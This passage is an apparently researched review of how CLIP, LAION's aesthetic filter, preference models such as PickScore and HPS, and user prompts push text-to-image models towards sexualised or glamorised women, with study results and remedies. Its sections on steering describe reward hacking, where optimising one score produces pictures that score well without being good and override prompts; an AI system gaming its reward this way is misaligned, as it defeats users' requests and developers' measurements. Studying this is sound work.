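$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y)}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ over all the pictures}}.$$

By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The test on professions compared 20 pictures of women ($X$) with 20 pictures of men ($Y$), all from Google Images searches such as "female CEO" and "male CEO". The researchers left out sexually suggestive pictures. Set $A$ contained phrases like "person to kiss" and "person to have sex with", and set $B$ contained job titles. A positive $d$ means that CLIP associates the sexual phrases, relative to the job titles, more strongly with the pictures of women than with those of men.

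The test on emotion used waist-up photographs of ten white women, each posing with the same expressions in a black shirt and in a black bra. The phrases were pairs such as "angry woman" and "woman". A positive $d$ means that the emotion word fits the pictures with the shirt better, as one would expect if CLIP's output depended less on a woman's emotion when she is partly dressed.

The table shows the results. For the emotions, it uses the stronger of two levels of expression. The last column gives the results for ViT-L/14, the version of CLIP whose text encoder early Stable Diffusion used to process prompts.

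| Test | Significant in | Significant values of $d$ | $d$ for ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 3 of 9 models | 0.60 to 0.65 | −0.07 |
| Medicine | 7 of 9 | 0.66 to 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Business | 8 of 9 | 0.68 to 1.20 | 0.68 |
| Anger | 7 of 9 | 0.70 to 1.37 | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Sadness | 5 of 9 | 0.51 to 1.61 | 0.33 (not significant) |
| Happiness | 3 of 9 | −1.08, 0.68 and 1.26 | −1.08 |

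The effects are often large, but ViT-L/14, the version that matters most for image generation, differs from most of the others on emotion. It shows no significant effect for anger or sadness, and it links happiness more strongly with the women in bras. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that "happy" may partly reflect the viewer's pleasure. The photographs include no men, so it isn't clear whether CLIP would treat shirtless men the same way.

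The results on professions are harder to interpret than they look, because $d$ depends on how the sexes differ in similarity to both the sexual phrases and the job titles. Suppose that the pictures of women and men both have an average similarity of 0.20 to the sexual phrases, but that the job titles score 0.24 for women and 0.26 for men. Then $s$ is −0.04 for women and −0.06 for men. If the standard deviation is 0.02, $d$ is 1.0, a large effect that comes entirely from job titles such as "CEO" matching the pictures of men better. The published effect sizes don't separate this job stereotype from sexualisation, and the strong result for business may well reflect a good deal of both.

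### How those associations could reach a picture

Stable Diffusion 1 uses CLIP's text encoder to turn the prompt into numbers, which guide the removal of noise. If CLIP encodes "female manager" more like a caption for a glamour shot than it does "male manager", the image model starts from a description that already leans towards glamour. This is plausible, but the tests above compared pictures with phrases and did not trace how Stable Diffusion processes a prompt. The image model also learns its own associations from captioned web pictures, so it is difficult to tell how much CLIP adds.

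An older system, VQGAN-CLIP, provides more direct evidence. It changes a picture repeatedly until CLIP scores it as a good match for the prompt, so CLIP's associations influence the result. Wolfe and colleagues made 100 pictures each for "an 18 year old girl" and "an 18 year old boy". One researcher judged 75% of the female pictures to be sexualised and another judged 88%, compared with 9% and 12% of the male ones. The part of the system that draws the pictures was trained on a different collection, ImageNet, which may also have contributed.

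The same pictures can be used to check Laborde's NSFW detector, which flagged 47% of the female pictures and 3% of the male ones. It missed sexualised pictures of both sexes, but apparently a larger share of the male ones. Sexualised pictures were about 16 times as common for women as for men by the detector's count, but seven or eight times as common by the human counts. The male figures come from only a handful of pictures, but they suggest that this detector exaggerates the ratio between the sexes.

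CLIP also influenced which pictures a model could learn from. LAION-400M includes only image-caption pairs with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.3. For LAION-5B, the threshold was 0.26 to 0.28, depending on the language, according to Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way*. Birhane and colleagues give the example of a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. A caption describing her as an astronaut with the American flag scored 0.28, while one describing her as "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" with the flag scored 0.31. The LAION-400M filter would have rejected the true caption and kept the false one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second caption also mentions the smile and the jumpsuit, both visible in the picture. A better test would change only the words "astronaut" and "housewife".

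### Selecting the attractive pictures

LAION also used CLIP to build a collection of attractive pictures. It trained small models to predict, from CLIP's embedding of a picture, how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" (Schuhmann, 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*). The question doesn't mention people or bodies, so any preference about women must come from the raters, the pictures they saw or CLIP.

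Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, reconstructed how Schuhmann made the predictor from blog posts, code and an unlisted video. He combined three sets of ratings:

| Set | Pictures | Raters | Median ratings per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | Users of an English-language photo contest site, 2002 to 2012 | 201 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI-generated pictures | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
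| LAION-Logos | 26,730 web pictures | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1 |

The score for a typical AI-generated picture in the training data therefore records one person's opinion. The 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings in that set. In the photo contests, people judged how good a picture was for a theme such as "skyscapes", but the predictor treats their votes as general ratings of beauty. Schuhmann gave the three sets equal weight because this suited his "subjective taste", and he invited others to improve on the model. LAION has acknowledged the shortage of ratings. Thoukydidis and hlky, in *Collaboration Between LAION and the Stable Horde*, describe the sets as "limited" and announce a plan to collect more.

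According to the documentation for the AI-generated set, its raters were mostly Western and their tastes would lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". Such raters might well prefer a picture of a dramatically lit warrior to one of a bricklayer in the rain, which is one way action-heroine framing could gain an advantage. Taylor and colleagues did not test this. The set's creator did not survey the raters, so the number of men among them is unknown.

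LAION ran the predictor over the English part of LAION-5B and published subsets with different cut-offs. About 1.2 billion pictures scored at least 4.5, and about 625,000 scored at least 6.5. Researchers often use the smaller set to fine-tune models. Stable Diffusion's main training used a lower cut-off. According to CompVis, the research group that published the model, version 1.1 learned from general LAION data, and versions 1.2 onwards were trained further on an "improved aesthetics" subset of pictures that scored above 5.

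### Women score well, nudes do not

To find out whose pictures the strict cut-off favours, Taylor and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI} = \log \frac{P(\text{term and high score})}{P(\text{term}) \times P(\text{high score})}.$$

As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 captions mention a woman and 100 of the 10,000 pictures score at least 6.5. By chance, ten high-scoring pictures would mention a woman. If 20 do, then

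$$\text{PMI} = \ln \frac{0.002}{0.1 \times 0.01} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

If only five do, the PMI is −0.69, and if exactly ten do, it is zero.

Among the terms for gender, sexuality, religion and ethnicity that the researchers tested, "woman" or "women" had the highest PMI and appeared in 15,706 captions in the top set. Captions mentioning men appeared there less often than chance would predict, even though the raw data contain more men than women.

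The preference does not extend to all women. "Latina" and its variants, including "Latino", had a PMI of −0.95 and appeared in 26 of the roughly 625,000 captions. The strict filter is therefore unlikely to be the source of the sexualised Venezuelan and Colombian women. The pornography in the unfiltered data is a more plausible source.

The predictor may favour the kinds of pictures in which women appear, rather than women themselves. High-scoring pictures come disproportionately from websites where artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px. A woman on such a site is probably more likely to be posing for a portrait than a woman in a shop's catalogue or a company newsletter. Mood could also matter, because Girrbach and colleagues classified 33% of the captions for men as negative, compared with 21% for women, and among the contest photographs used to train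 the predictor, those on themes like fear had received lower scores. Scoring portraits of women and men with the same pose, lighting and expression could test these explanations.

The filter favours pictures of women without favouring nudity as such. In WikiArt, only 3 of 1,923 nude paintings (0.16%) scored at least 6.5, compared with 693 of 14,112 portraits (4.9%), so a portrait was about 31 times as likely to pass. With a cut-off of 6, 6% of nudes and 40% of portraits pass.

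Taylor and colleagues nevertheless see a male gaze in the predictor, because it selects pictures of women and its design followed one man's taste. The caption counts alone don't establish this, since they show that women are present but not how they look. The researchers also write that the predictor might be better described as a measure of photorealism, which fits the results for paintings at least as well as a male gaze does. Nearly all the street scenes by the Paris painter Edouard Cortès scored at least 6.5, while only one of 762 works by Picasso did.

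The predictor could still favour sexualised photographs, even though it gave nude paintings low scores. Some of those paintings may have scored low because of their style rather than their subject, since abstract and cubist works did too. A glossy photograph of a woman in a tight top has more in common with a realistic portrait than with a painted nude, and it could pass both the aesthetic cut-off and an NSFW filter. A researcher could test this by photographing the same carpenter in work clothes and in a tank top, at the bench and in a crouch, and comparing the scores.

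### From the data to the finished picture

The best evidence that training data shape the output concerns which sex appears. For a long list of social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", Girrbach and colleagues calculated the share of women among the LAION-400M pictures whose captions used each word. They then generated 100 pictures of each category with Stable Diffusion and calculated the share of women in those. In a linear fit, the share in the training pictures explained about 64% of the variation between categories in the generated pictures. For CLIP, the figure was 57% to 71%, depending on the test pictures.

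This relationship is strong, but it is a correlation and concerns representational bias. The researchers also assume that LAION-5B, which Stable Diffusion learned from, is similar to LAION-400M. Testing whether the result extends to sexualisation would require comparing, for example, the share of female carpenters in work clothes in the training data with the share in the output. The material for this largely exists, since the team has produced a caption for each labelled person, and its examples mention details like a dark blazer or clasped hands.

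The claim that the aesthetic filter makes generated women more glamorous is an inference, because no study discussed here has trained two models that differ only in the filter. The early versions of Stable Diffusion allow a rough comparison, since version 1.1 came before the training on high-scoring pictures and version 1.4 came after it. Girrbach and colleagues generated pictures with both and found that the training data explained 64% of the variation in the share of women for version 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4. They didn't compare the women's clothes or poses.

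Anyone could compare the two versions by giving them the same prompts for carpenters and site managers. If the women in version 1.4 were more posed and the men were not, the filter would be a plausible cause, but so would version 1.4's additional training. A better experiment would separate the two by training one copy of a model on high-scoring pictures and another copy on a random selection of the same size, then comparing the results.

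Outsiders can rarely find out what data current models were trained on. Stability AI says only that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large was trained on a wide variety of data, including "synthetic data and filtered publicly ...". Taylor and colleagues suggest that lawsuits and public criticism have made developers more cautious about disclosure. Companies have used the LAION predictor on their own private collections, and developers also use it to score finished pictures, so it may have influenced models that never used LAION's data, though nobody outside the companies can say how much.

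### Better data as a remedy

If lopsided data cause lopsided pictures, developers could try to balance the data. Some evidence suggests that the choice of data matters, although it comes from models that match pictures with text rather than models that generate pictures. *FairDeDup* (2024) examines deduplication, in which developers remove near-identical pictures to make training cheaper. Ordinary deduplication sometimes made gender disparities worse, while a version designed for fairness reduced them, in some cases to below their level with the full data.

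Because the output follows the data so closely, balancing the number of women and men would probably affect how often women appear more than how they look. If a developer closed the gap by adding the highest-scoring pictures of women, most of the additions would be portraits, and the model would learn still more about posing. To draw a woman laying bricks, the model needs pictures of women laying bricks in bricklayers' clothes.

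Birhane and colleagues contrast LAION's estimate that $5,000 would pay for another billion image-text pairs with the slow, costly and often distressing work of cleaning a collection of billions. They also note that a cleaned version may not replace the original. The curators of ImageNet recommended removing 2,674 of its 2,832 categories of people, but other developers kept using the full set.

Removing sexual pictures isn't a complete solution either, since F-Lite produced nudity after training only on images marked as safe. Doh and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion 3.5 shifted women's faces towards "attractive" despite reported improvements in data curation. Ghosh, who found the sexualised images of Venezuelan women, told the University of Washington that expecting "better" data to solve such problems "misses a lot of nuance", because some associations come from long-standing social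 habits. These limits are hardly a reason to keep pornography associated with the word "aunty" in the training data.

Taylor and colleagues raise a different objection, that greater inclusion can itself do harm. The aesthetic filter already includes women at a high rate, which the researchers see as part of the problem. Women and photographers did not agree to this use of their pictures, and a model trained on more pictures of women may also be better at producing sexual images of real women. The researchers mention "nudification" apps and the use of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make such images, but acknowledge that they can't know whether those systems relied on LAION's data or predictor.

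They recommend abandoning a universal beauty score rather than trying to make it fairer. Developers would measure specific properties, such as photorealism, and state which ones they selected for. For pictures of work, a useful property might be whether the person is visibly doing the job. Developers could also commission photographs from tradeswomen who agree to their use in training, which would address consent when the pictures are collected. It would not stop someone from later using the model to undress a woman in a picture without her consent.

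## Scoring models trained on human preferences

Sexualisation could also enter after an image model has been trained on web pictures, when developers tune it using scores from a preference model. Researchers have examined both these scores and the human choices used to train the preference model.

### From choices to a score

PickScore is one of the best-documented preference models. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) describe how they built it from choices people made in a web app while generating pictures for their own purposes. A user typed a prompt, saw two pictures, and chose one or declared a tie. The app replaced the losing picture with a new one, and the user chose again. The training data contained 583,747 choices by 4,375 people, whom the researchers found through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit.

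The researchers then trained a version of CLIP to predict the choices. It gives a score, $s$, to each combination of prompt and picture. If the two pictures for a prompt score $s_1$ and $s_2$, the predicted probability that the user chooses the first is

$$P = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}.$$

If two images have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring image's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the model so that these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

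The data record which picture people chose but not why. Suppose that 55% of people choose the picture with the prettier bricklayer when two pictures are otherwise equally good. The model will learn to score that picture higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$. This lead is small, but picking the top scorer from many pictures magnifies its effect. If half of 100 candidates show the prettier bricklayer, and other differences spread the scores in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the top scorer will show the prettier bricklayer about three times in four.

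PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for random guessing. Human annotators, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, scored 68.0%, but they didn't know what the user had hoped to see.

Some of the choices involved sexual pictures. Kirstain and colleagues blocked a list of explicit phrases and banned users who generated NSFW content, but they acknowledge that some remained. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite an earlier study that found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. Users who wanted a sexual picture presumably chose the more sexual of the two, so PickScore may have learned to reward sexual appeal in general. It could learn to do so only when the prompt calls for it, because the prompt is part of its input. If it hasn't, image generators that use its scores could sexualise pictures for users who didn't ask for that.

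### Where developers use the scores

The simplest use of a scoring model is to generate many pictures and keep the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues made 100 pictures for each of 100 prompts, and annotators preferred PickScore's choice to an ordinary picture from the same image model 71.4% of the time. The researchers added phrases such as "breathtaking" and "award-winning" to many of the prompts to vary the pictures, so PickScore could choose from pictures that were already more glamorous than the user had asked for.

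To get higher-scoring pictures, developers can also fine-tune an image model, which changes its internal settings, or leave it unchanged and adjust the random noise from which each picture starts. Researchers also use the scores to compare finished models.

Preference tuning is common in current models. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, checked the documentation of the 18 open models listed on LMArena, a popular public leaderboard, in August 2026. Ten had been tuned towards human preferences, three had not, and the documentation for the other five was unclear on this point.

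### Steering the noise

*ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to steer the starting noise. A program generates a picture, scores it, and calculates how to change the noise to raise the score. It makes a small change in that direction and repeats the process. The method uses models that produce a picture in a single step, because tracing the score back through dozens of steps is slow and unstable.

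Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO to find out what different scores reward. For a fixed prompt $p$, an image model $G$ and a score $R$, they looked for the noise $\varepsilon^*$ that maximises the score:

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} R(G(\varepsilon, p), p).$$

Starting from ordinary random noise, the program took 100 steps of the form

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \eta \nabla_{\varepsilon_t}\left[K(\varepsilon_t) + \lambda R(G(\varepsilon_t, p), p)\right].$$

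Here $\nabla$ is the direction of steepest increase, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the score. The term $K$ keeps the noise similar to ordinary random noise, because the image model may produce nonsense if the noise becomes too unusual.

The prompts described everyday scenes, as in "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". The researchers combined two sexes, six racial or ethnic groups and 35 situations, such as holding a book, eating a pizza or standing next to a fire hydrant. Some prompts left out the race, the situation or both. A few situations, such as running on the beach, could explain light clothing in the first picture, but they would not explain why people wore less as the score rose.

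The three image models were SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and a one-step version of PixArt-α. The researchers steered each with one score at a time: the preference models PickScore, ImageReward and HPS, as well as CLIP and the LAION aesthetic predictor. As a baseline, they used a score based only on the amount of fine detail in a picture, which involves no training data. If steering with this score had removed women's clothing just as often, the preference models would not be the cause.

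Steering image generation with PickScore raised the NSFW rate by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Skin exposure rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The largest rise in the NSFW rate, 25 points, came from combining PickScore with PixArt-α. In the published examples, women lose clothing or adopt sexual poses as the score rises, and one ends up in a bra and underwear.

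The other scores had smaller effects overall. ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor produced a similar gap between women and men in the NSFW rate, but only with SD-Turbo. The researchers don't point to such a gap for HPS or CLIP. The finding therefore applies mainly to PickScore, not to preference models in general.

The paper's main text describes the baseline as adding fine detail, but the appendix describes it as removing detail. If it removes detail, it might favour smooth skin over patterned clothes and so not be neutral. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline may have biases of its own.

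Abdel Magid and colleagues also steered the images more strongly than ReNO's designers recommend. They used one score and 100 steps, while the designers, Eyring and colleagues, combine several scores and usually stop within 50 steps. Optimising a single score for too long may produce pictures that score well without being good, a problem known as reward hacking. The experiment is therefore a stress test that shows the direction in which PickScore pushes images, but probably exaggerates how far an ordinary user's pictures would move in that direction.

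### When women turn into men

Steering by some scores has a different effect when the prompt doesn't mention the person's sex. In a second experiment, Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts about 15 occupations, such as "photo of a doctor", and searched for starting noise that would produce, for example, an Asian woman. They then steered the noise as before. Steering by ImageReward turned more than 39% of the women into men, and steering by CLIP turned more than 26%. Steering by HPS turned 89% of the non-White people White, and steering by ImageReward turned 76%.

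Starting noise that makes "a doctor" an Asian woman may be unusual, so any change to it might return the picture to the model's typical doctor. The researchers partly tested this by steering towards lower scores. People who weren't White then mostly stayed that way, which suggests that the direction of steering matters. The gender figures for CLIP are less certain, because the program that classified the people was also based on CLIP and may have responded to changes that a human viewer wouldn't notice.

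The preference data may explain why the scores differ. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) examined people's choices between a picture of a woman and one of a man doing the same activity. In the Pick-a-Pic data, people more often chose the woman for 11 of 18 activities. In HPDv2, the dataset behind version 2.0 of HPS, they more often chose the man for 18 of 26. The first result could easily be luck, since 18 coin tosses give at least 11 heads about a quarter of the time. But each model's scores favour the same gender as its preference data. On average, HPSv2.0 scored pictures of men 0.60 standard deviations higher than pictures of women, while PickScore scored pictures of women 0.12 standard deviations higher.

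Cai and colleagues then tuned a video model with each score and gave it prompts that did not specify the person's sex, such as "an Indian person is baking". Before tuning, about 90% of the people in its videos were men. Tuning with HPSv2.0 raised this to 96%, while PickScore lowered it to 69% and HPSv2.1 to 61%.

PickScore therefore reduced a representational bias in one experiment and increased a presentational bias in another.

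The scores also follow stereotypes about jobs. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared matched pictures of women and men and found that pictures of men tended to score higher for male-dominated jobs, and pictures of women for female-dominated ones. With the prompt "a carpenter", steering might therefore push the image towards a man. The prompt "a female carpenter" discourages that change, so it may be easier to raise the score by changing her looks or clothes, though nobody seems to have tested this.

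### Attractive faces as better pictures

Mannering and colleagues studied an earlier step, how people judge images. They asked 47 people to rank the faces in each of 20 sets of four. They told participants that AI had generated every face, but two in each set were real photographs from a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the pictures by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated how attractive each face was, from 0 to 100.

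The main test compared only the two real photographs in each set, because neither could contain errors made by an image generator. People tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge fidelity (p = 0.0018). The tendency was stronger when they ranked by aesthetic preference (p = 0.028 for the difference).

The participants rated attractiveness after the ranking, so they may have called a face attractive partly because they had just ranked it highly. A flattering photograph may also be a better photograph, with softer light or sharper focus. The researchers checked that none of the real photographs carried a "blurry" label, but this doesn't rule out subtler differences. Showing the same person before and after a small change to the face would better separate the effect of looks from the effect of photo quality.

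To see whether this could distort a leaderboard, the researchers ran 10,000 simulations using the participants' choices. Sites like LMArena show users pictures from two models and convert their choices into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. In the simulations, a team of less attractive real faces (average rating 34) competed against a team of more attractive AI-generated ones (average 68). The AI-generated faces finished about 124 points ahead. Under the usual Elo formula, their expected share of wins is

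$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-124/400}} \approx 0.67.$$

When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points. But their advantage in attractiveness was also smaller, at 10 points, compared with 34 points for the AI-generated faces in the first case. Mannering and colleagues say they constructed both scenarios to show how a leaderboard could go wrong, not to show how far any existing one has.

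The preference models had the same bias. The researchers used software to strengthen or weaken 40 features in 100 portraits, one feature at a time, which gave 16,000 pictures. The features included "young", "chubby" and "attractive". They then measured how closely each model's scores followed the strength of the edits. "Attractive" had the strongest correlation for four of the five models: PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). For ImageReward, it came fourth, at 0.30.

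Editing a face's attractiveness may also change its apparent age, its skin or the picture quality, so the researchers also tested HPSv3 on real photographs, where the correlation fell to 0.35. If the relationship is linear, attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in those scores ($0.35^2 \approx 0.12$), which is still a lot for something that has nothing to do with picture quality.

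### Younger and more feminine faces

Mannering and colleagues used these scores to fine-tune two image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 and a smaller face generator with PickScore. In both, predicted attractiveness rose over three rounds of training, and the faces became younger and more often female. The program that predicted attractiveness had learned from people's ratings of photographs, so it may itself score young and feminine faces higher. The researchers used a separate classifier for age and sex.

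They also used HPSv2.1 to steer the noise for 300 faces from PixArt-α. Most faces kept their sex, but 61 changed from male to female and only three from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. The shift towards women is the opposite of the drift towards men that Abdel Magid and colleagues found with ImageReward, and it fits Cai and colleagues' finding that HPSv2.1 leans slightly towards women.

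The steering could override the prompt. Given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", PixArt-α produced images with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, which rose to 0.87 after 20 steps of steering with HPSv2.1. For SDXL-Turbo, the average rose from 0.49 to 0.69. HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward images that match the prompt, but here it evidently rewarded attractive faces more.

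### From faces to bodies, and from steering to training

The table sets out what these experiments found for each score.

| Score | Correlation with "attractive" edits | Sexualisation after steering | Effect on women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.64 | Largest rise, mostly in women | More women in videos |
| HPS | 0.68 (v2.1), 0.52 (v3) | No gap between the sexes singled out | Fewer women in videos with v2.0, more with v2.1 |
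| ImageReward | 0.30 | Larger rise for women with one image model | Over 39% of women became men |
| CLIP | Not among its five strongest | No gap between the sexes singled out | Over 26% of women became men |
| Aesthetic predictor | Not among its five strongest | Larger rise for women with one image model | Not reported |

HPS rewards attractive faces but apparently sexualised women less than PickScore did, though the two studies may have used different versions of HPS. Rewarding attractive faces therefore seems at least partly separate from rewarding bare skin, and PickScore does both. The sexual material in PickScore's training data could account for the difference, but nobody has retrained PickScore without that material to check.

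Neither study measured action-heroine or dance-like framing. Abdel Magid and colleagues describe sexual poses from examples and didn't count crouches or strides. A preference model might reward a dramatic crouch on a girder, because people choosing between two pictures may well pick the more exciting one. Researchers could test this by running the same steering on pictures of female and male carpenters and having people code the poses before and after.

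Fine-tuning on the same kind of choices seems to sexualise pictures much less than steering does. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a later version of the Pick-a-Pic data. With prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a detector flagged 4.4% of the original model's pictures, 5.4% of the tuned model's, and 5.8% of those from a model tuned with another method. With a safer set of prompts, the share rose from 1.0% to 1.3% for both methods.

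These figures aren't directly comparable with the 19-point rise for women. The researchers used a different detector and didn't report women and men separately, and many of the prompts probably didn't ask for people. If one picture in five showed a woman and the whole increase occurred in those pictures, a one-point rise overall would be a five-point rise in pictures of women.

Commercial systems are even harder to judge because companies can tune their models on private data, combine several scores and block sexual pictures after they are generated. The steering experiments show what could happen if a company relied heavily on a score like PickScore, but they can't show whether preference tuning is the reason the carpenter in Foka's DALL-E and Midjourney project wears a tank top.

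### Correcting the scores

The easiest way to reduce the bias is to ask people a different question. In the study by Mannering and colleagues, asking about fidelity instead of aesthetic preference reduced the simulated Elo gap from 131 points to 117, so most of the bias remained. ImageReward's relatively low bias may have a similar explanation, since its annotators had to consider fidelity, harmlessness and the match with the prompt, and to describe and rate the pictures before ranking them. Participants in Mannering's study who took longer also tended to show less bias, but this result wasn't statistically significant.

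The researchers also tried to remove attractiveness from finished scores. If $S$ is the original score and $A$ is the predicted attractiveness of the face, the corrected score is

$$\hat{S} = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1.$$

A negative $\beta_0$ takes more points from more attractive faces. To find suitable values, a program minimises

$$\lVert S - \hat{S} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, I(A; \hat{S}).$$

The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the originals. The second, mutual information, measures how much information the corrected score contains about attractiveness, and is zero when it contains none.

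The test used 9,000 pictures from each of five image models, scored by four preference models. The average correlation between score and attractiveness fell from about 0.22 to 0.05. For HPSv3 scoring Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures, it fell from 0.33 to 0.09, and the scores themselves changed only slightly.

The correction needs 1,000 pictures from each image model for calibration, and it relies on a program that matches people's yes-or-no labels for attractiveness only 81% of the time. Any bias in that program carries over to the corrected score. The researchers also didn't check whether tuning an image model with the corrected scores would produce more ordinary faces, or whether those scores still predict people's choices as well as the uncorrected scores do. A similar correction for skin exposure might reduce sexualisation, but it would need an exception for swimmers.

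Cai and colleagues built millions of preference pairs in which a woman and a man did the same thing, and labelled the woman as the winner every time. Tuning a video model with a scoring model trained on these pairs reduced the share of men from about 90% to 65%. They argue that a neutral score would have left the original imbalance in place. But the labels favoured the woman regardless of how she looked. To correct the portrayal as well, developers could pair two pictures of the same female carpenter and label the one in work clothes as the winner.

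Developers can also use a score to reduce sexualisation directly. Xing, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Focus-N-Fix*, fine-tuned the old Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a score that falls as a picture becomes more sexually explicit. Ordinary fine-tuning of this kind may change the whole picture, so they added a penalty for changes outside the problem area:

$$J = r(\hat{I}) - \beta\, \lVert (1 - M) \odot (\hat{I}_0 - \hat{I}) \rVert.$$

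Here $r$ is the score, $\hat{I}_0$ is the original model's picture, $\hat{I}$ is the new one, and $M$ marks the sexualised area. The formula penalises changes to the background but not changes to a bare chest.

The test used 100 non-sexual prompts that made the original model produce overly sexual pictures. One prompt of this type, "A statue of a mermaid", produced nude torsos. Eleven people judged the pictures for each prompt.

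| Method | Less sexualised | More sexualised | Worse match with the prompt or more visual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59% | 11% | 52% |
| Focus-N-Fix | 69% | 1% | 26% |

Even the better method made about a quarter of the pictures worse in some other respect. Still, the experiment shows that developers can tune a model to produce less sexualisation that nobody requested, at least when the model is old and especially prone to it. The results don't distinguish women from men, so it isn't clear whether the method narrows the gap between them.

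### Do preference models only report what people like?

A developer might defend preference models on the grounds that they only reflect what people like, and this is partly true. PickScore was trained on the choices of real users making pictures for themselves, and it predicts those choices better than other people can. If users like attractive faces, a company that supplies such faces is arguably just doing its job.

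Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) accept in *Position* that an average taste exists, but object when it overrides an individual user's request. In one example, the prompt was for a poorly lit picture full of visual noise. HPSv3 gave a score of 0.17 to a picture that followed the prompt and 11.56 to a conventional picture that didn't. The same thing happened when steering replaced unattractive faces with attractive ones. A user who asks for a tired bricklayer in the rain may have similar trouble, because many of these scores also favour bright pictures and cheerful expressions.

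Guo and colleagues also question whose taste the scores represent. About 89% of the annotators for HPSv3 were between 18 and 40. They had to agree closely with professional artists to take part, and the developers trained the model only on pairs with very high agreement among annotators. This makes the data cleaner but removes cases where people disagree. If 40% of people preferred the bricklayer in a hard hat to the one with flowing hair, a dataset built this way would probably leave the pair out.

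The argument about individual requests doesn't fully apply to sexualisation by default. Someone who types "a female eating a pizza" hasn't mentioned clothes, and Guo and colleagues think a system may reasonably follow general taste on details the user hasn't specified. So the developer's defence is stronger here, if people do prefer the more sexual picture.

The experiments don't show that people prefer the steered pictures. Abdel Magid and colleagues measured the pictures with software and didn't ask people which ones they liked. PickScore's predictions may also no longer match what people like, because Pick-a-Pic's users compared pictures from ordinary models, while steering searches for pictures with much higher scores. A simple test would be to show users the first and last picture for the same plain prompt and ask which they prefer. Their answer may depend on what the picture is for.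 Someone who likes a picture of a glamorous bricklayer while trying out an app might still reject it for a safety leaflet.

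## Prompts: what users ask for and what they get unasked

Preference models learn from the pictures people choose, but users also influence pictures more directly through their prompts, and some ask for women in bikinis.

### What people type

In *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men*, Asadchy and Schich (2024) examined prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 14 million pictures that early Stable Diffusion users made on the chat platform Discord, along with the 1.8 million different prompts they used. They selected prompts that contained words like "man" and "guy" or words like "woman" and "girl", but not both. About 68% of these prompts described women.

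The median prompt was 23 words long, and the median was higher for prompts for women than for prompts for men. A longer prompt leaves less to the model's defaults, but the extra words may describe the lighting or an artist's style rather than the woman.

To find the words that best predict a female subject, the researchers gave each word in a prompt a weight, which is high if the word is rare in other prompts. They then trained a logistic regression on equal numbers of prompts for women and men. It estimates

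$$P(\text{woman}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i \beta_i x_i)}},$$

where $x_i$ is the weight of word $i$ and $\beta_i$ is a learned coefficient. A word with a large positive $\beta_i$ makes a woman much more likely. The regression got about 77% of prompts right, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows some of the strongest predictors, in the researchers' own groups.

| Group | Women | Men |
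|---|---|---|
| Looks | beautiful, bikini, braided, sexy, pretty, gorgeous, lips, warframe | handsome, beard, jaw, bald, old, stare |
| Strength | goddess, giantess | iron, masculine, lion, burning, god |
| Roles | engineer, witch, princess | none |
| Celebrities | Gal Gadot | Steve McQueen |

"Engineer" surprisingly appears on the women's side. Asadchy and Schich suggest that men's jobs are missing because users focus on men's faces. Another explanation is that a user who wants a male engineer can type "engineer" and will probably get one. The keyword search would miss that prompt but find "female engineer". This could also explain some of the surplus of prompts about women.

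"Warframe" is the name of an action game in which ancient warriors wear suits that are part machine and part organism. Asadchy and Schich classify the word as a description of appearance because the female suits tend to have hourglass figures and tight armour. It is the clearest example of action-game imagery in these users' prompts. Gal Gadot, who played Wonder Woman, and the comic artist Liam Sharp, who drew her, are also among the predictors for women.

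A user who types "warframe" may only want an armoured fighter, but also gets an hourglass figure. The study covers prompts, not images, so it doesn't show whether the women in the resulting images were crouching, striding or standing.

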